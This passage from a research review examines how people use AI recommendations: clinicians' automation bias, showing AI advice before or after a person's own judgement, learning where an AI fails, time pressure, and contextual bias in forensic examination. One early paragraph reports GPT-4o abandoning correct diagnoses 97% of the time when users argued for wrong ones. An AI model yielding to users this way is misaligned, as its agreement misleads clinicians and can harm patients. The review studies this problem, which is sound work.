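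In another test, the researchers argued against the models' diagnoses. GPT-4o changed a wrong diagnosis every time they argued for the right one, but it also changed a right diagnosis 97% of the time when they argued for a plausible wrong one, so its agreement gave the clinician almost no information about which diagnosis was right. The GPT-5 configurations that did more reasoning changed a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also corrected a wrong one only 26% to 28% of the time. A doctor who cannot get such a system to change its diagnosis therefore still does not know who is right.

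Starting the clinician's input with a statement that the clinician was not confident in it removed much of the damage to the models' lists. At its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 recovered the roughly 10 points it had lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. However, a doctor who is wrong but confident would not add this warning.

For models that readily conform to the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the AI produces its own diagnoses before the clinician enters any reasoning. This only restricts what the AI receives, so a doctor could still record a judgement first, have the software send the AI only the case, and then compare the two answers. Something close to this happened by accident in the study by Everett and colleagues, where some of the physicians who broke the instructions pasted in only the case, without their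 own answers.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI's answers, so their trial shows little about how clinicians respond to bad recommendations. Other experiments addressed this directly but did not compare the two orders.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The supposed AI suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

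In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone before getting a language model's help. They answered 70.8% correctly unaided and 82.6% with the model's help. They adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%) when they had been right and it was wrong.

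The physicians therefore gave up a right answer in about 35% of the cases where the model was wrong, close to the share of lay participants who did so in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues. The tasks were too different for a proper comparison, but medical training clearly did not prevent physicians from abandoning correct answers they had reached on their own. They still followed the model much more readily when it was right.

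Training in AI use does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT when they had the option. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

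The same group then tested whether a behavioural nudge, a prompt that steers people's attention without restricting their choices, could reduce the harm. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with or without the nudge. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult the recommendations at any time. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

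The nudge had two parts. The first showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to set their general expectations. The second gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the nudged group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

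The traffic light could help because, unlike the benchmark figure, it described the particular case and could show physicians where to look more closely. The trial tested the two together, so the light's contribution cannot be separated from the figure's. Higher reasoning scores also do not establish that physicians got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, since they may have become more careful about every case.

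The lights may also have worked better here than they would in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other language models may detect inserted errors fairly easily. A model's own mistakes can come from gaps or misleading patterns in training data that other models share. All three could then approve the same wrong answer, and the physician would see a reassuring light beside it.

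### When each order works better

These studies answer different questions, and only three of them compared the two orders.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | AI flags shown with the X-ray or after a reading | Does order change how far specialists follow an AI? |
| Barinov and colleagues | An AI score shown after a rating or, weeks later, with the images | Does order change how well specialists separate malignant from benign lesions? (Practice may explain part of the gain.) |
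| Everett and colleagues | AI first or AI second, with no planted errors | Which workflow gives better average answers when the AI is usually right? |
| Lopez and colleagues | AI answers with and without a clinician's reasoning | How does the clinician's input change the advice? |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | The same physicians' answers with and without AI | How often do physicians accept right advice and resist wrong advice? |
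| Qazi and colleagues | Recommendations with or without a nudge | Do warnings about reliability help when half the advice is wrong? |

The veterinary study shows why the better order depends on the AI's accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues analyzed right and wrong AI answers separately for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the correct answer is most certain. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its flags at once were correct 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who read the images first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%.

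Showing the flags at once therefore raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 points when the AI was wrong. These effects cancel out if the AI is right in two-thirds of cases, so showing the flags at once gives more correct answers only if the AI is right more often than that. The AI in this study was right on 94% of all findings. At that accuracy, the same figures give about 94.0% correct answers with AI first and 92.3% with judging first. The 2-point and 4-point differences could both be due to chance in a study this small, so the two-thirds threshold is only an illustration.

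An average treats every mistake as equally harmful. Let g be the gain from showing the AI first when it is right, l the loss when it is wrong, and k how many times more harmful a mistake is when the AI is wrong. AI first does less harm overall only if the AI's accuracy is above

k × l ÷ (g + k × l)

With g = 2, l = 4 and k = 1, this gives the two-thirds threshold. If the AI's errors tended to involve life-threatening conditions, where a mistake did ten times as much harm, the threshold would rise to about 95%. Judging first would then be the better choice with an AI that was right 94% of the time, even though showing the recommendation first would still produce more correct answers.

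The same reasoning helps explain the result of Everett and colleagues. The AI alone scored 87% and the physicians alone 75%, so almost anything that moved physicians towards the AI's answers would raise their average. A physician who copied the AI's answers without reading the case would also have scored about 87%, more than either group achieved. A hospital that wants physicians to catch the AI's rare mistakes would need a trial that randomly assigned physicians to the two orders, planted some errors in the recommendations, and kept the AI from receiving the physicians' initial answers, and none of these studies did all three.

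## Recognising when the recommender is wrong

Both lay participants and clinicians often gave up correct answers when the AI was wrong. To avoid this, people need some sign that the recommender is likely to be wrong about the case in front of them. Context can provide that sign only if it tends to differ between cases where the recommender fails and cases where it succeeds.

### When a fact is a warning

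Suppose a mission computer makes ten recommendations, four of them wrong, and some cases have a storm above the landing site. The table compares two ways the storms might be distributed across the ten cases.

| | Storm in all 4 errors and 2 of the 6 correct cases | Storm in 2 errors and 3 of the 6 correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error in a storm | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Chance of error without a storm | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
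| Right decisions if the commander accepts everything | 6 | 6 |
| Right decisions if the commander rejects every recommendation made in a storm | 8 | 5 |

In the first column, a storm is a useful warning of error. In the second, the computer has a 40% chance of error with or without a storm, so the commander can't use the storm to judge whether the computer is wrong. A commander who treats the storm as a warning does worse than one who accepts every recommendation.

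Bayes' rule gives the same result:

odds of error in a storm = overall odds of error × (share of errors with a storm ÷ share of correct cases with a storm)

In the first column, the overall odds of error are 4 to 6, and storms are three times as common among the errors as among the correct cases. The odds of error in a storm are therefore 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. In the second column, storms are equally common among errors and correct cases, so a storm does not change the odds.

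A fact that is useless alone may still be informative when combined with the recommendation. In the second column, suppose both wrong recommendations made in storms were "execute the landing" and all three correct ones were "abort". A commander who rejected only "execute" recommendations in storms would catch both errors without rejecting any correct recommendations.

Most recommenders are wrong less often than this, which makes warnings harder to use. Suppose the computer is right in 90 landings out of 100, and storms are again three times as common among the errors, appearing in all 10 errors and 30 of the 90 correct cases. The chance of error in a storm is then only 25%. Rejecting every recommendation made in a storm would catch all 10 errors but reduce the number of right decisions from 90 to 70. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than three times as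 much harm as rejecting a right one. Otherwise, a storm is a reason to check the recommendation more closely rather than reject it automatically.

### Learning where the recommender fails

The commander in these examples knows how often storms and errors occur together. Most users have to learn this from experience. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn a recommender's error boundary, the line between the conditions in which it is reliable and those in which it fails.

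The researchers hired online workers to play a game in which they checked objects on an assembly line, with 25 workers for each version. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Workers could accept its answer or click a button to compute the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn a high score only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

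On average, workers made better choices as the game went on. For one worker, the AI, called Marvin, always failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, the worker stopped accepting its answers on small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones. They made most of their mistakes in the first 45 or so rounds, before working out that color didn't matter.

Workers learned simple boundaries more easily. They earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because workers then had more possible patterns to consider.

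The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. Workers still learned to make the right choice when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on any others. When it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, the share of workers choosing correctly stayed near 50%.

The payoffs may partly explain that failure. Marvin was wrong on 15% of the other objects, so accepting its answer on one of them earned an average of only 1 cent, and workers had little reason to stop using the button. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which may make learning look easier than it was.

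Workers in the game received feedback after every decision. Participants in the Mars task got none during the scored landings, and in many real decisions feedback comes late or never. A pilot who rejects a recommended airport and lands safely elsewhere doesn't find out whether the first airport would have been better. Without feedback, people can judge a recommender only by whether its recommendations match their own judgment, so they can't detect the mistakes they share with it.

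Developers can instead tell users where the system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling people how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, based on developers' testing. A commander told that the computer is unreliable in dust would not have to lose several probes to find out. The commander would still need the weather screen to know whether there is dust today, so descriptions of where the AI fails are most useful when combined with context about the case.

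Knowing where an AI fails can also help people work around the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers made AIs stop fighting in particular situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this rule could better choose when to use the AI, and could draw enemies out of that area to keep the AI working. The paper suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may be a better teammate than a more capable one whose behaviour is hard to predict.

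When developers update a system, what people have learned about it can become out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updates should remain compatible with users' expectations. Bansal and colleagues cite related experiments in which updating an AI to a more accurate version could make the team perform worse, because the new version failed in cases where people had learned to trust the AI.

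### Facts the recommender used and facts it lacked

Errors can look random to a person who cannot see the facts that distinguish them. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes their medicine, which the electronic record may not show, while the AI may have more recent test results than the doctor. The doctor can learn the pattern if the AI tends to fail on patients who skip their medicine, but not if its failures depend on a trend in test results that the doctor hasn't seen.

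People can check a recommender's work against the context it used, and any context it lacked gives them new evidence. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) measured the value of that new evidence in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists.

The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. They always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probability estimates, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray.

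Most radiologists saw different patients in each of the four experimental conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' cases in all four, with at least two weeks between readings. A further 35 read 50 patients' cases first without the AI and then with it. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

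Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answers (p < 0.05). The AI's predictions brought their estimates 18% closer to those predictions but, on average, no closer to the specialists' answers, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

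The benefit of history was small, roughly one percentage point on the probability scale. The specialists had also seen the history, so radiologists who saw it were more likely to agree with them. Even so, the result supports showing people facts that the AI lacks.

The effect of the AI's predictions did not differ significantly between radiologists who had the patient's history and those who did not. Context seems to have improved the radiologists' own judgement without making them noticeably better at using the AI. The experiment did not vary whether the history came before or after the AI's prediction, so it cannot show whether a different order would have helped.

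### Why the radiologists combined the evidence poorly

Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. An ideal radiologist would have b and d equal to 1 and would count only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already know.

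The researchers estimated that radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 (b) and their own reading a weight of 0.87 (d). In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

For example, a radiologist might put the chance of pneumonia at 20% and then see an AI prediction with a strength of 4. If the prediction were independent evidence, the right answer would be 50%. If it were based only on the same shadow the radiologist had seen, it would add nothing and the right answer would still be 20%. The estimated model predicts that the radiologist would answer about 30%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

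Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's can make the AI's predictions harmful, whereas giving the AI too little weight, by itself, only makes them less useful. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and the AI puts this patient's chance at 40%. Taken alone, that prediction is a reason to think the patient more likely to have the condition. But if the radiologist has already seen a marked shadow that would normally lead the AI to predict 80%, the lower figure should make them less confident that the patient has it. A radiologist who ignores the overlap will become more confident instead.

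The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist in the wrong direction in about 22% of the readings they analysed. Seeing the AI's prediction did make those estimates worse, by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimates improved by 0.111 in the 25% of readings where ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist in the right direction and not too far. They worsened by 0.033 in the remaining 54%, where the radiologist might overshoot. Weighted by the share of readings in each group, these effects almost exactly cancel out, which fits the lack of any average benefit.

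Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister how they would estimate these models and choose between them, so this evidence is weaker than the main results. They conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, so radiologists would rarely see the AI's predictions.

### Telling right advice from wrong

Evidence from 2026 suggests that people in other fields also find it hard to tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* reanalysed ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

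Those averages correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.43 and a response bias (c) of about 0.63. People could tell right advice from wrong only a little better than chance, and they strongly tended to keep their own answer. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, this tendency led them to reject more right advice than wrong.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a form of assistance for people when an AI is unsure. They used 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small language model, had low confidence. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

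This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points when they were wrong, a gain that was not significant. People had mostly adopted correct answers, and there was little sign that they got better at catching errors.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people about the parts the model was least sure of. This helped on tasks such as answering questions about long texts, but not on detecting deception. They suggest this was because the parts covered the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. If so, the extra information would not have helped participants tell honest answers from deceptive ones.

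To catch the model's errors, people also need knowledge that the model lacks. Across a larger set of questions, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9%, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers and the model's could have raised accuracy above the model's by at most 8.9 percentage points.

### Keeping the human judgement independent

If people judge AI advice poorly, one alternative is not to show it to them. *Beyond AI advice* tests a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Agudo and colleagues similarly proposed asking a third party to examine disagreements.

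In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people given AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. On average, the first person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The table uses the study's averages to compare ways of settling those disagreements.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total correct (of 34) |
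|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without seeing the advice | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI's answer always wins | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The second person was hardly better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.48 on these figures, but they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. On average, following the AI in every disagreement would have done as well as the tree, although the tree beat the AI alone in some of the datasets. The tree's clearer advantage is that a person still approves every decision and nobody has to resist a persuasive recommendation.

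The skill of the people involved also matters. If p is each person's accuracy and q is the AI's, and their mistakes are unrelated, the tree's accuracy is

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The terms cover three cases: the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the second agrees with them, or only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the tree is right about 93% of the time if each person is right 80% of the time. If each person is right only 70% of the time, the tree is right about 87% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

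One drawback of the arrangement is that it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Another is that it was about 12 points less accurate than the advice arrangement when the AI was wrong, because people often make the same mistakes as the AI, and nobody reviews the case when the first person does. At the study's average accuracy, the advice arrangement would do less harm overall if mistakes in the cases the AI gets wrong were more than about three times as harmful as other mistakes.

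The researchers simulated the confirmation tree by pairing unaided answers that people had already given. A real tiebreaker would know that the first person and the AI had disagreed, and might therefore be more careful or more hesitant.

### How errors change trust

Noticing an error may also change how much people trust the recommender in later cases. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 participants 14 images that an AI had classified, either as military security risks or as social media content harmful to children. Most participants saw the AI make one mistake, flagging a harmless image, and the rest saw none. The mistake was severe or mild, and came first, last or at a random point.

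Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Participants who saw an early mistake had time to watch the AI recover, and some said their opinion of it had improved. Participants gave their ratings straight after the final image, so the extra loss of trust from a late mistake might fade.

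Freel and colleagues' overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting, either alone or in combination with severity and timing, so the results do not establish that people react differently when the stakes are higher. They still conclude that late, severe errors damage trust most in high-stakes settings, because the significant differences between individual groups appeared only in the military version.

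Earlier studies of robots disagree about whether early or late failures reduce trust more. Freel and colleagues cite one in which a failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than an earlier failure, and another in which severe errors reduced trust more at the beginning. Studies also disagree about severity, with some suggesting that any noticeable error reduces trust by a similar amount. The belief-adjustment model would explain a larger effect from late errors, because in that model evidence against a claim lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and trust should be high after a run of correct answers. But a serious early failure could also make people more suspicious of everything that follows.

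A general loss of trust makes people more cautious but does not help them recognise errors. A commander who sees the computer fail in dust would need to lose trust in it mainly when conditions are dusty.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kind of case an AI gets wrong affects how much people use it, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 participants ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

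Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. At the success rates shown in the demonstration, using the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by much less than the tool's apparent value did, although participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted they could.

Failures on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on complex ones (23 cents compared with 25). The researchers had expected an AI that fails on easy tasks to seem less predictable to people. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were equally easy to notice, and that people may accept an unfamiliar error boundary if it is clear. An experiment to test this would also need to vary how easy the pattern is to learn.

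## Time pressure, workload and context that misleads

Many participants in the experiments described so far, including everyone in the Mars task, could take as long as they liked over each decision, unlike a pilot with a failed engine. Reading context and forming a judgement both take time, and some context is irrelevant or wrong, so asking people to do either before they see the AI's recommendation can sometimes do more harm than good.

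### Advice before or after the answer, against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1 point, a correct medicine that addressed fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. A simulated AI recommended a medicine and gave a short explanation. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

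One group worked without the AI, one saw its recommendation first, and one answered first and could then revise. A fourth group got a random mix of the three. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one for a recommended 60 seconds per alien. Participants could go over the 60 seconds, but the timer turned red at zero.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked alternately with and without the timers. Those who had worked with timers kept working fast without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. A second experiment therefore had 316 people work for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without them. Overreliance in the table is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed.

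| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Recommendation first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Judgement first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly on any of these measures. With timers, people who saw the recommendation first were 14 seconds faster per alien than those who judged first (p = 0.02), but they followed more of the poor recommendations (p = 0.04). Scores were similar, partly because half of the poor recommendations were second-best medicines that still earned half a point.

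Whether the extra speed is worth the extra overreliance depends on how the time saved is used. At these average rates, someone who sees the recommendation first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while following about seven poor recommendations. Someone who judges first would treat about 22 aliens and score about 17 points, while following about four. If patients are waiting, judging first is better only if following each poor recommendation does extra harm worth more than about 1.7 points. If there are only 20 patients and time to see them all, the faster arrangement can't gain points by treating more patients.

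When people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, the effect of time pressure can also depend on which step is hurried. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time for their initial judgement had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to revise it usually reduced reliance. A hurried person may therefore keep their first answer, whether or not it is right.

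Overreliance varied between participants, and those who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten. The half who overrelied less scored higher with the AI than both people working without it and the AI alone. The other half did not outscore both. Some of this difference is inevitable, because following fewer poor recommendations raises a person's score, but it largely held when the researchers grouped participants by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten.

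With timers, overreliers in the random-mix group scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles they scored about the same either way and were faster with the recommendation first. For people who overrelied less, answering hard puzzles first took longer and did not clearly improve accuracy. A designer might therefore require only people who tend to overrely to answer first, and only in hard cases. This evidence is exploratory because it comes from about 46 people split into two groups.

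Such a system would also have to identify people who overrely on the AI. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict overreliance. Past behaviour did, but measuring it requires knowing when the AI was wrong, which an employer could find out only by including test cases with known answers. Switching between arrangements may also increase overreliance. Without timers, people who saw the recommendation first only some of the time followed more poor recommendations than people who always saw it first (p = 0.001).

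### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied time pressure with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

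The researchers modelled each AI-assisted estimate as a weighted combination of the person's earlier estimate and the AI's. With the countdown, the weight on the person's estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight on the AI's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Under this model, an AI estimate 20 points higher would raise the final answer by about 8 points without the countdown and about 10 with it. A separate 0-to-1 measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown (p = 0.017).

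Rosbach and colleagues counted a change as harmful if a person whose unaided estimate was on the right side of a threshold switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. The threshold was 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. Harmful changes occurred in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7%). In another 29, the AI moved someone from the wrong side to the right one. There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but their average error was higher with the countdown (28 percentage points, compared with 19). The researchers did not test these figures for significance because there were so few cases.

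Giving the AI more weight under time pressure can be reasonable. When the experts worked alone, their average error was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. The AI's estimates were no worse when people hurried, so it made sense to rely on them more. When the experts had the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

The shift in weights may also overstate the change in people's attitude to the AI. Nobody assessed the images a second time without the AI, so the researchers could not separate its influence from ordinary variation between readings. Hurried estimates probably vary more, and this kind of analysis gives less weight to a person's earlier estimate if it is noisy. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people depended more on automation under time limits and another in which they depended less. The AI's estimate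 was always visible from the start of the second round, so the experiment does not show whether it would have influenced people less if they had judged first.

### More information, less time for each fact

When time is short, every fact a person reads leaves less time for the others. Suppose a pilot can read six items before acting, and one of them is critical. The pilot will see it if the display holds six items, but has only an even chance if the display holds twelve and doesn't indicate which ones matter. Highlighting the critical item would help, but the designer must know in advance which item that is. Highlighting the wrong one can mislead pilots, as the red runway warnings did for some pilots in the simulator study by Zhang and colleagues.

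Extra steps add effort or time even without a strict time limit. Context raised mental demand and effort in the Mars task, and physicians who answered before consulting an AI tended to spend longer on each case.

When police find a print at a crime scene, an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) searches a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints, which an examiner compares with the print from the scene. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) inserted altered lists into the routine casework of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study. In the first experiment, each examiner worked through 160 lists of 10 or 20 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons across all examiners. Most lists contained no match. In the rest, the researchers placed the matching print at the top,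 near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

Examiners missed the match in 27% of the comparisons that contained one. They spent less time on the matching print when the list had 20 candidates than when it had 10 (p = 0.001), but they did not miss it more often. Quicker comparisons were more likely to end in a miss. *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data* (Busey, Heise and colleagues, 2021) found the same association among 121 examiners, who also looked at fewer regions of the prints they missed. Neither result proves that haste caused the misses. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites evidence that longer candidate lists do reduce accuracy for faces.

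The position of the match had no significant effect on misses overall, but in fast comparisons examiners were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top (p = 0.007 for the interaction between position and speed). They also spent longest on the matching print when it was at the top. These effects of position remain uncertain, because a third experiment, which altered both the order and the computer's similarity scores, found no significant overall effect of position on misses or comparison times.

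In the first experiment, examiners declared 49 false matches, mostly in the first two positions on the lists, and some examiners missed a true match further down. In 37 cases the examiner had marked more than one match in the same list, which suggests misclicks, but the other 12 were also concentrated near the top.

AFIS lists the most similar prints first, so similarity alone could explain some of the clustering of false matches at the top. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners made these errors even when the true match was on the list, but a wrong print can closely resemble a poor-quality mark whatever else is on the list. In their second experiment, they shuffled some of the lists, and false matches again clustered at the top, which makes an effect of position more likely.

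Giving examiners a ranked list is a mild form of showing the recommendation first, because they see which candidate the computer ranked highest before they have compared the prints. Unlike the list's length, its ranking can mislead even an examiner who has time to look at every candidate.

### Background facts that point to an answer

Context can also mislead people who are not in a hurry. Stewart and Kukucka describe an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports a covert test of five experts, most of whom changed their minds about prints from their own old cases when given different case information. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found 29 studies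 across 14 forensic disciplines that showed such influence. The effect tends to be stronger when the evidence is ambiguous, which is also when people most want help.

Stewart and Kukucka tested the effects of background information and computer scores separately. They asked 149 members of the public to compare a robber's face with three candidates that a facial recognition system had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the robber. In one task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the robbery and one as having served in the military. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate said to have committed similar crimes, 26% the prisoner and 23% the veteran.

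In the other task, each candidate had a random confidence score. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber's, but they chose the three candidates about equally often. The background facts therefore affected decisions, while the scores affected only perceived similarity. The comparison is imperfect because one task used Black faces and the other white faces, and only 14% of participants met the researchers' standard on an attention check.

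Inattention may explain why a quarter of those who picked someone chose a man who had been in prison during the robbery. But his imprisonment only shows that he didn't commit the crime. It is irrelevant to the examiner's task, which is to judge whether two photographs show the same person.

An investigator who later combines the examiner's opinion with the suspect's record may count the record twice. Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty are 1 to 10. A facial match on its own multiplies these odds by five, and the record multiplies them by three. Together they raise the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability of guilt. If the examiner has already let the record strengthen the match and the investigator adds it again, the odds become 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

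The main argument against showing context first as a general rule is that context can mislead. A striking background fact can suggest an answer as effectively as a recommendation does, and people may then interpret ambiguous evidence to fit that answer. If the AI recommends the same answer, the agreement looks like independent confirmation. Reading the context also takes time and attention, so a person who sees it first may be slower, more confident and no more accurate than someone who saw the recommendation alone.

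### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have responded by controlling the order in which examiners receive information. In linear sequential unmasking, examiners record the features of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's print. They then compare the two and document any change to their first analysis. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure also restricts which changes they may make. An examiner who sees the suspect's print too early can reason backward, finding features in a smudged crime-scene print because the suspect's print has them.

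According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because of such circular reasoning. In 2004 it had wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* lists confirmation bias and the unusual similarity of the two prints among the causes. A search of tens of millions of prints is likely to find some that look very similar to the one being searched.

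Dror and Kukucka's 2021 expanded version applies the idea to forensic decisions in general. Experts receive only information relevant to their task, and they start with the evidence itself. They then receive the rest in an order based on how strongly it could bias them, how objective it is and how relevant it is. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist who examines the body before receiving other information about the death.

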